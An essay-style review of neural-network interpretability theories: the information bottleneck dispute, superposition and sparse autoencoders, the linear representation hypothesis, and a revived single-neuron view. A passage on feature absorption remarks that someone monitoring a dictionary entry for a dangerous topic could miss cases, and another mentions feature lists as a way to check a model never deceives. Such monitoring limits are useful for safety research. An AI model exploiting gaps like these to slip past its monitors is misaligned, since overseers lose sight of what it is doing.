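Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented at a conference in 2018, reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with the widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. ReLU layers also did not compress in a larger network trained on MNIST, where they used an estimator that assumes a little noise in each activation instead of sorting activations into bins.

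They also trained linear networks, whose neurons output their summed inputs unchanged. By assuming a fixed amount of noise in the activations, they could calculate the information in these networks exactly. The linear networks did not compress, but one generalized well and another overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30% of the inputs compressed and still overfitted. Compression and generalization each occurred without the other, so compression can't be the reason networks generalize in all cases, though it might help in some.

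The experiments most clearly refuted the claim that random drift causes compression. When Saxe and colleagues computed each weight update from all the training examples at once, which removes the random sampling, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. ReLU networks went through the shift towards noisy corrections but did not compress. Random drift was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compression.

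In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered to its task and 70 that did not. The network's total information about the input showed no compression, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still learning the task, not in a separate phase. This suggests the narrower claim that networks may discard information about irrelevant inputs without compressing the input overall. Researchers can test this on tasks where they know which inputs are irrelevant.

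### The dispute over estimators

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied in 2017, while the paper was still under public review for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote the reply, titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues then applied a new estimator to a ReLU network and saw both phases again.

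Blaming the estimator for the ReLU result was legitimate by Duhem's argument, provided that someone could check the estimator independently. Nobody could do that for these networks, because the exact mutual information was either infinite or, in most layers, constant.

Consider a tanh neuron that receives one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, as a real number with unlimited decimal places.

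1. Specifying such a number exactly takes infinitely many bits.
2. The network is deterministic, so a given input always produces the same activation.
3. The tanh function always increases, so different inputs produce different activations, unless the weight is zero.
4. The exact activation therefore identifies the exact input, and the mutual information is infinite before, during and after training.

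With a finite set of inputs, the information is finite but doesn't change. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that a tanh layer has a different state for each input under practically any choice of weights. The original experiment had 4,096 inputs, so every layer should have had log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. When Saxe and colleagues measured the networks at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits.

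To get a mutual information estimate that changes, a researcher has to blur the activations, either by sorting them into bins or by assuming noise that the network doesn't contain. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(T) − H(T|X). With binning, the input determines the bin, so H(T|X) is zero and the estimate equals H(T), which measures how evenly the activations spread over the bins. The estimate therefore depends on where the researcher puts the bin edges.

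Suppose a tanh neuron has four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and its weight grows from 0.5 to 3 during training.

| Weight | Activations | Edges at −0.5, 0, 0.5 | Edges at −0.9993, 0, 0.9993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | four bins in use: 2 bits | two bins in use: 1 bit |
| 3 | −0.99999, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999 | two bins in use: 1 bit | four bins in use: 2 bits |

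With equal bins, the neuron's measured information falls by 1 bit during training, because the larger weight pushes its activations towards −1 and 1. With the other edges, it rises by 1 bit. Those edges correspond to sums of −4, 0 and 4, so they are evenly spaced in the tanh function's input rather than its output. The exact information is 2 bits throughout, because the four activations always differ.

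Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins this way for the original tanh network, and compression disappeared from most layers. They also considered a linear network with two weights in a row. Halving the first weight and doubling the second changes the network's estimated information about the input, but not its output or how well it generalizes. The estimate therefore can't explain generalization by itself.

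Better statistics would not have settled the dispute, because an estimate can't get closer to a true value that is infinite. Estimates are limited even when the mutual information is finite. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples can't grow faster than ln N.

Later experiments also disagreed. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found that ReLU networks of identical design compressed in some runs but not others. When they averaged 50 runs, the phases mostly cancelled out. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in a network design common in image recognition, even with tanh.

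*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) compared 20 such sets of experiments. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the five negative results came from Shwartz-Ziv and Alex Alemi, who studied idealized networks of infinite width. Shwartz-Ziv included it in a dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Geiger also judged the evidence that compression causes generalization less convincing than the evidence that it doesn't.

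The general claim that training compresses the input could therefore be maintained only by choosing a suitable estimator. A defender could choose among many estimators and bin widths, much as with the flexible theory that has many versions, so another observation of compression was weak evidence for the claim. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) adds a function to the theory so that it covers training runs with or without a compression phase. Unless that function predicts which runs will compress, neither outcome is evidence for or against the theory.

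### Putting the noise into the network

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the networks. They added random noise to every hidden neuron during training and use, which made the mutual information finite and allowed it to change. A little noise did not hurt accuracy on MNIST, where networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 made about 50 errors on the validation images, as ordinary networks did. In some of the noisy networks, information about the input did fall during training.

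Noise makes two states hard to tell apart if they lie close together in activation space. As training gathers inputs of the same class into a tight cluster, it becomes harder to infer from the noisy state which input produced it, so the mutual information falls. Goldfeld and colleagues found in their experiments that the mutual information followed the degree of clustering, whether or not it fell overall. They also showed that the binned measurements tracked clustering in ordinary networks without noise. The 2017 experiment had therefore detected a real effect, but that effect could not have been a loss of mutual information.

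This refinement improved the theory because researchers can measure clustering from the distances between states, without estimating information. But the refined theory also claimed much less. Goldfeld and colleagues found more evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization, and they left for future work the question of whether clustering helps networks generalize.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations could take at most 256 values per layer, so the bins were part of the network and the information could be computed exactly. On the original task, tanh networks compressed in the output layer and the last hidden layer, while ReLU networks compressed only in the output layer. A ReLU network trained on MNIST with a hidden layer of two neurons showed slight compression in its hidden layers but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks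 exceeded 95% and lost almost no information in any hidden layer. So compression was not always an artefact of the bins, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't general.

### Generalization bounds and language models

The theory also has some mathematical support. Geiger cites a proof that, for inputs with finitely many possible values, an estimate of I(X;T) appears in an upper bound on the generalization error. Such a bound can guarantee good generalization when the information is low, but it doesn't imply that networks with high information generalize badly. It is therefore compatible with the results of Saxe and colleagues. The bound also does little to explain ordinary networks, because a quantity that stays at 12 bits throughout training can't account for what training achieves.

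In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) revived the two phases for large language models, describing training as lossy compression, like that used for MP3 files. They tracked the open OLMo2 models through training. X was the current token (a word or piece of a word), plus up to three preceding tokens in some analyses, and Y was the same number of tokens that followed. To estimate information, they compared the direction of each layer's state with 100 random directions, which served as bins with soft edges. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about the following text rose first, and information about the input later fell.

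This success deserves some credit, since the prediction was years old and the result for the 1-billion-parameter model shows that the measurement could have come out differently. But it tests a different claim from the original. In the 2017 theory, X was the whole input, and compression came from noise in training and was supposed to prevent overfitting. Conklin and colleagues measured information about a few tokens and did not test the effect of noise. Instead of measuring overfitting, they compared the benchmark scores of 47 finished models. The ratio I(Y;T)/I(X;T), their measure of how close a model is to optimal compression, had a correlation of 0.52 with those scores. That doesn't show that compression improves a model. Information about which of two answers people prefer had a higher correlation, 0.76, though it plays no part in the original theory. Under the clustering account, we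 would also expect information about the current token to fall as training groups together tokens with similar continuations.

Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true bottleneck limit for large vocabularies, so they measured optimality against a simpler, looser limit, at which the ratio equals 1. Rare sequences push the ratio towards 1 for reasons unrelated to learning. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, X and Y would each identify a single state, the two estimates would be equal, and even an untrained network would score 1. The results for single tokens are therefore more informative than those for longer sequences. Scores for randomly initialised networks would show how large this effect is.

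Conklin and colleagues suggest that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model failed to compress because it was too small for its data. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training, which they attribute to too little training. Together, these explanations could explain away a failure at any size, but they also imply that compression depends on the amount of training text per parameter. The smaller Pythia model was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, the larger one on about 43, and the OLMo2 model on about 4,000. This would become a testable prediction if someone specified the range of tokens per parameter in which models compress. They could then train the larger Pythia model on enough text to reach that range and see whether it begins to compress.

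## Superposition and linear features: refinement or redefinition

The information bottleneck theory concerns how much a layer retains about its input, while the more popular linear representation hypothesis concerns how the layer stores that information. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. Superposition is the further idea that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that mention the hypothesis by name, 447 of them from 2025. By then, several results had not fit the hypothesis, and some of its defenders had changed the definition of "linear".

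The idea of linear features goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender. The pattern is less regular than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

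### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

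h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads feature i by measuring how far h extends along Wᵢ. It then adds a constant from the list b and turns negative results into zero. Training minimizes the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

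With five features and two dimensions, the result of training depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, meaning seldom zero, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

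Opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. If one member of a pair is active, the reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero. Only when both are active do they cancel. A pentagon causes more trouble, since neighbouring directions are 72° apart and partly overlap. Suppose each direction has a length of about 1.2 and each constant is about −0.45. The network then recovers a single active feature with a value of 1 exactly, but it makes mistakes when two features are active:

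| Active features (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent. Such mistakes matter less when they are rare. Two or more of the five features are active in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in 8% at 90%.

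Elhage and colleagues explain the outcome as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. Without the ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so networks never use superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and describes an intermediate state, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out.

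The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, and when the features were very sparse, every neuron became highly polysemantic. But they chose the features themselves, and they wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

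### Four claims in one

Someone who maintains that a language model works like the toy model is making at least four claims:

- Features exist, in the sense that a layer's state breaks down into parts that people can understand separately.
- The network encodes each feature linearly, as a direction.
- There are more features than dimensions.
- The features account for all of the network's computation.

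A network could encode features as directions without having more features than dimensions. It could also represent a thousand features in superposition and still do much of its computation in ways that no list of features describes. Elhage and colleagues expected linear features and superposition to be widespread, and believed that networks only sometimes do without superposition. The claim that features account for all of a network's computation matters most for safety. They hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and so gain confidence that it would never, for example, deliberately deceive anyone, but an incomplete list would not justify that confidence.

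*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which a layer's state is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a weighted sum of activations is enough to read a feature back. For example, if a layer stores two features in the single number h = x₁ − x₂, the representation is linear. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no linear reading recovers more than half of the variance of both features, while a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare. So if a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to read a feature, fails to find it, the network may still represent that feature linearly.

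Polysemantic neurons led researchers to propose superposition, but they do not by themselves show that it occurs. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, "cat" and "car", in perpendicular directions halfway between the neurons' axes:

neuron 1 = 0.7 × cat + 0.7 × car

neuron 2 = 0.7 × cat − 0.7 × car.

In a layer with two neurons, each neuron can respond to both cats and cars even though the layer represents only those two features and they do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without referring to neurons, using the overlap between feature directions and a decoder that can recover the features. A neuron may also look polysemantic because people don't recognize the single property it detects, and in 2026 some researchers revived the view that most neurons have one main function.

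Elhage and colleagues supported the theory with several observations about real networks. For example, later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain more polysemantic neurons. The theory would explain this if later layers detect rarer features, because rarer features lead to more superposition in the toy model. But researchers already knew these facts, and had proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons.

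The meaning of "feature" was also loose from the start. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last and admitted it was slightly circular. They remarked that even non-linear codes can be seen as "linear representations with more exotic features". Researchers who redefine the features this way whenever they find a non-linear code can never find a counterexample to the claim that features are represented linearly.

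### Readable dictionaries

If a layer stores sparse features along overlapping directions, a researcher who sees only its activations should be able to recover those directions. The method is to look for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one state. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. For a list of activations a, it computes

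z = ReLU(Ea + c)

a′ = Dz + d,

where z is much longer than a. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖a − a′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. E and D are tables of weights, c and d are lists of constants, and λ sets the strength of the second penalty. Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a candidate for a feature's direction.

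In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) built dictionaries with many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used for language models. In 2024, their colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

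This success deserves credit because readable dictionaries played no part in building the toy model. They therefore count as a novel prediction under Worrall's test, which asks whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory. But they were not a complete surprise. Elhage and colleagues mention that researchers had already found interpretable structure by assuming something like superposition, and in 2017 Subramanian and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to make word embeddings more readable.

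The prediction does worse on Musgrave's test of whether the best rival implies the same result. A rival explanation is that the readable structure comes from the text. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, so text is already sparse, and even a network that only scrambles its input will preserve some of that structure. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this explanation in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They had a language model describe each dictionary entry and tested how well the description predicted where the entry would be active. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

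Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose dictionary directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high readability score therefore doesn't show that training put the features there, or that the SAE found the right directions.

A defender can reply that entries from random networks should mostly pick out particular words, while some entries from trained networks respond to an idea that many words can express. This reply is fair and leads to a better test, in which an abstractness score counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score on a random network. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is also stronger evidence than a readable description because it was an intervention. It shows that the model can use the direction, but not that the model's other computations consist of such directions.

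### Splitting, absorption and the missing remainder

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one entry often splits into several. For example, an entry for dogs may be replaced by entries for particular breeds. If each feature is a definite thing inside the network, it is unclear which dictionary has the right list. A defender of the theory can say that both "dog" and "greyhound" are features and that the larger dictionary has finer resolution. But then the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, and a dictionary large enough to have an entry for every input would count as the most detailed.

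Chanin and colleagues described a more specific problem, absorption, in 2024, using entries that activate on words with a particular first letter. An entry for words that start with "s" may activate on nearly all of them but not on a few, such as "short". The likely reason is the penalty on active entries. To rebuild the state for "short", the SAE could activate both the entry for the letter and an entry for the word, but the penalty is smaller if the entry for "short" includes the letter's direction and only that entry activates.

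Absorption counts against the auxiliary assumption that dictionary entries are the network's features. It does not count against superposition or linearity, because it would occur even if the network worked exactly as the toy model does. To reduce absorption, researchers have since trained nested dictionaries, in which a small set of general entries has to reconstruct the network's activations without the specific ones. This is a good kind of repair because it comes with a specific cause and a prediction that removing the cause will remove the problem. Absorption also shows that a readable entry can mislead. Someone who monitors the entry for a dangerous topic could miss exactly the cases that have their own, more specific entries.

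Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, suggested that much of what is missing is very rare features. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also recall small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah estimated that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. He compared the missing features to dark matter and thought it might be "effectively impossible" to find the rarest ones.

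The estimate assumes that a model which knows about a coffee shop has a direction for it, which is part of what needs testing. Features too rare for anyone to find could also account for any amount of activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. But the proposal is testable. Text about San Francisco mentions the coffee shops more often, so an SAE trained only on such text should learn them and leave much less unexplained there. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cast doubt on this proposal by comparing SAEs of different sizes. The larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same pieces of text as the smaller ones, and part of the error seemed to contain few features left to learn. Engels and his colleagues suspected that the SAE itself introduces some of the error.

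In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well a method detects a concept in a model's activations and how well it steers the model's output towards that concept. Writing an instruction in the prompt steered the model better than any method that changed its activations. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task, although other researchers later replied that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

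These comparisons test tools, and a tool can perform poorly even if the theory behind it is correct. The difference between two averages is itself a direction in activation space, so its success at detecting concepts supports the view that those concepts are encoded linearly. But the results weaken the claim that SAEs find the directions a network uses, since a dictionary of those directions should have had an advantage.

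### Circles and onions

SAEs are one way of measuring features. Engels and colleagues challenged the theory more directly by looking for features that a single direction can't capture. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lie on a circle in activation space. They also found that models use these circles. A model asked which day comes two days after Monday can get the answer by moving around the circle, and when the researchers changed the position on the circle, the model's answer changed.

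The circle of weekdays counts against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, unless people accept "horizontal position on the week circle" as a feature. A defender of the claim could describe the circle with a horizontal and a vertical direction, but neither has a sensible meaning alone, because a day's horizontal position does not identify the day.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of exception in gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, when they trained them to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks learned to encode a token's position by the size of its contribution rather than by a direction. A rough analogy is the number 3.52, whose digits are at different scales. Csordás and colleagues compared these scales to the layers of an onion. They tested this account by using learned scaling factors to change the token at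 a chosen position. Larger networks of the same type had linear representations.

Elhage and colleagues roughly anticipated the conditions for such an exception in 2022, when they suspected that networks tend not to use non-linear codes but suggested looking for them in networks with very small bottlenecks. The result refutes the claim that networks always use linear codes, but a defender can still claim that networks with enough room do. This restriction is reasonable if someone can state in advance how much room is enough. Otherwise, a defender could explain away any later exception by saying that the network didn't have enough room.

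### The 2024 definition

The circles led Anthropic to revise its wording. In the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models* had combined two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, and the other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the mathematical claim and gave up the requirement of a single dimension. A feature can now be a circle or another curved shape, which he called a manifold, provided that it meets two conditions:

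- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the layer's state is the sum of their contributions.
- Intensity as scaling: moving a feature's contribution closer to or further from zero changes how strongly the feature is present but not what it means.

The days of the week can meet both conditions. Each day lies at a different angle around a central point, about 51° from the next. Doubling the distance from that point makes the representation of Tuesday stronger, but only a change of angle can turn it into Wednesday.

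The onion code breaks the second condition because the meaning of a token's contribution changes with its size. If the second token's contribution is a tenth as large as the first token's, multiplying it by ten moves the token from the second position to the first. The revised definition therefore includes the circles but still excludes the onion code.

It also rules out features that change one another's contributions. Suppose the word "not" shifts the layer's state by one amount when a sentence is about money and by a very different amount when it is about the weather. If the network encodes negation and topic as separate features, this violates composition as addition. Researchers could find evidence against linearity by measuring such shifts, or by scaling up a feature's contribution and checking whether later layers treat it as a stronger version of the same thing.

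However, the new definition rules out less than the claim that each feature is a single direction. It permits every network the old claim permitted, and some others. By Lakatos's standard, a revision that merely permits the awkward result earns no credit for it. In Olah's defence, *Toy Models* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, so the possibility was not an afterthought, though Anthropic never published the appendix. He also named a result that would count against the core, writing that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear.

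The definition sets no limit on the number of dimensions a feature can have, so someone could call the entire state of a 4,000-dimensional layer a single feature. With no other features to add, the claim that features combine by addition would be trivially true. To prevent this, a researcher has to state the number of dimensions in advance and show that the feature doesn't divide into simpler ones. Engels and colleagues proposed counting a multidimensional feature only if it can't be separated into parts that vary independently or that never occur together.

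Olah also suggested what might count as evidence for a genuine manifold. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a continuous circle over seven separate features that happen to lie in a ring. This would be a prediction, unlike the positions of the days themselves, which Engels and colleagues had already mapped. Olah was "not at all confident" that his definitions would last, and he recommended Lakatos's book on how mathematicians improve definitions through counterexamples. But the book's example of the hollow cube shows that a new definition can also simply exclude a counterexample.

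### All features, some features, or this feature

Lee and colleagues discuss a distinction that Smith drew in 2024. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all of their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some of them that way. The strong version is testable, and the circles and the onion count against it if directions have to be one-dimensional. Many examples show that the weak version is true, but no counterexample could refute it, because a defender can always answer, as Lee and colleagues put it, that the awkward case "wasn't one of the *some* features".

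Critics have gone further and attacked what they call the strong feature hypothesis, which adds that a long enough list of readable features would describe the whole computation. They argue that a network may use internal variables that correspond to nothing in its input, as a program uses a counter to track how often it has repeated a step. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate such a variable will probably find it meaningless. Their more fundamental argument is that a network may be able to do something without representing it anywhere. A chess program can choose good moves through the combined effect of thousands of small calculations, with no direction that represents "this move is better". If so, even a very long list of features would omit part of how the network works.

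Such unlisted knowledge is possible, but that does not show that language models have it. The critics are right, though, that the claim about all of the computation needs its own evidence, which examples of readable features can't supply. One test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Any drop in performance shows that this particular dictionary is incomplete, but defenders can still blame the dictionary rather than the hypothesis. The test therefore becomes informative only if they say how small the drop should get as dictionaries improve.

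Researchers can also learn something when they rescue the hypothesis by choosing different features. A small language model had been trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being told the rules or shown a board. Researchers used linear probes to read from its activations whether each square held a black or a white piece, but the probes were right only 62–75% of the time. This looked like evidence for a non-linear code. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99% accuracy in one of the middle layers.

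Nanda and colleagues had redefined the feature after a failure, as a defender of a doomed theory might, but the new feature made sense independently of the result, since the model predicts moves for both players in turn and the same rules apply to each. Probes for the new feature could also have failed. The new description let Nanda and colleagues change the model's moves by adding vectors for "mine" and "yours" to its activations. Few other descriptions of the board would have been as natural, so they had little freedom to choose one that fit the result.

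Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state the hypothesis for one feature at a time to prevent the other kind of redefinition. A claim would have to specify the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error it allows. It would also have to say whether the feature is only readable from the activations or whether the model uses it, which only an intervention can show. This would prevent people from supporting a claim with evidence that doesn't apply to it. For example, the mathematical arguments for linear representations concern only a model's last layer, while probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers.

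The proposal makes each claim testable but gives up generality. A list of results for particular features and layers is no longer a theory of internals, and researchers can't use it to predict what they will find in a new model. For that, they need a rule that predicts which features will be linear. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a candidate while studying how language models represent relations between pairs of things. Relations tended to have a linear form if their members often appeared together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do, but not if their members rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. This restriction rules out more than the weak hypothesis did, and anyone with access to a model's training data can check it on untested relations.

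### Manifolds and scaling laws

Once the theory allowed circles, researchers needed to explain why they appear. In the standard picture, overlap between features is harmful, so a network should spread them as far apart as it can. Language models instead place related features close together and arrange the months in order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the toy model's assumption that features occur independently.

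Prieto and colleagues trained a network like the toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to compress this list and recover it. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, which helped the network. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a little interference from one to the other improves the network's guess. The months formed a circle, and words clustered by topic. The clusters were clearest when the network had few dimensions and weakened when it had more. Adding weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, restored them.

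The circle is an accommodation, because Prieto and colleagues set out to explain a shape that Engels and colleagues had already found. It is better than an arbitrary fit, since the correlations came from the text and nobody adjusted them to produce a circle. But it is weak evidence for superposition in particular, because Prieto and colleagues got the same circle without a network, by applying principal component analysis, a standard method of summarizing data, directly to the word counts. The effects of width and weight decay are more informative. If the explanation holds for language models, those trained with more weight decay should have tighter clusters of related features.

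Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used superposition to explain scaling laws, in which a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of its size. They gave the features in a toy model different frequencies and varied the model's width m, the number of dimensions. With weak superposition, the model leaves out rare features, and the loss depends on how many it leaves out. With strong superposition, it stores all the features with some overlap, and the loss was proportional to 1/m over a wide range of frequencies.

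The 1/m comes from geometry. When many directions spread out evenly in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The loss in the toy model comes from squared interference, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and a loss that fell roughly as 1/m.

Scaling laws were already well known, so explaining why loss falls as a power of size is accommodation. The value of the power is closer to a prediction, because it follows from the geometry and Liu and colleagues did not tune the toy model to get it. But the theory had some freedom, because weak superposition can give the same value. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, weak superposition gives a loss of about 1/m^(α−1) at width m, which is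 1/m when α is 2. Word frequencies have an α of about 1, for which weak superposition predicts little improvement with width. The observed value therefore favours strong superposition if features are about as unequal in frequency as words, but nobody has directly measured whether they are.

The overlap that Liu and colleagues found in language models was partly unavoidable, because a model with a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions has to give some tokens overlapping directions, whatever the middle layers do with more abstract features. A stronger test would change the amount of superposition while keeping the width fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in the toy model by varying weight decay, and networks of the same width had a lower loss when superposition was stronger. Repeating the experiment in language models would also test the account of Prieto and colleagues,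 but the experimenters would have to separate the effects of superposition from the other effects of weight decay on training.

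## The return to single neurons: a rival reading of the same evidence

Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the best-known examples of these neurons, withdrew his support for that explanation. He studied single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. In a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons make sense as they are, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training an SAE to untangle them.

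The reaction was mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. Goodfire has money at stake. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, an article in The Information, reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That makes tests by people outside the company more valuable, and there are now several.

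### Cats, cars and dogs

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. This proposal is better than an unnamed shared property because anyone can test it by showing the network a V-necked sweater, or a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V. But the neuron also responds to cat legs, which a V shape explains less obviously.

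Cammarata also withdraws the example he and his colleagues had used to introduce superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, which counts against the old interpretation because there is no point in storing a feature that nothing reads back. He knows of no second published circuit of this kind, but people may not have looked very hard, so this shows only that the original evidence was thin.

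Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with newer design features that help deep layers learn, kept its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too. His ratings are the weak point, because he judged the neurons knowing what he hoped to find. Raters who didn't know which network a neuron came from would give a more reliable figure.

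Older networks may really be messier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons accounted for less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata could blame AlexNet's design, as he does InceptionV1's. He would then have to expect neurons to do better than principal components in his retrained network, which someone could test by repeating the comparison.

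### How a neuron grows

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later also responded to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think this combination was arbitrary. Under superposition it would be close to arbitrary, because a network could pack its features in many ways that work almost equally well.

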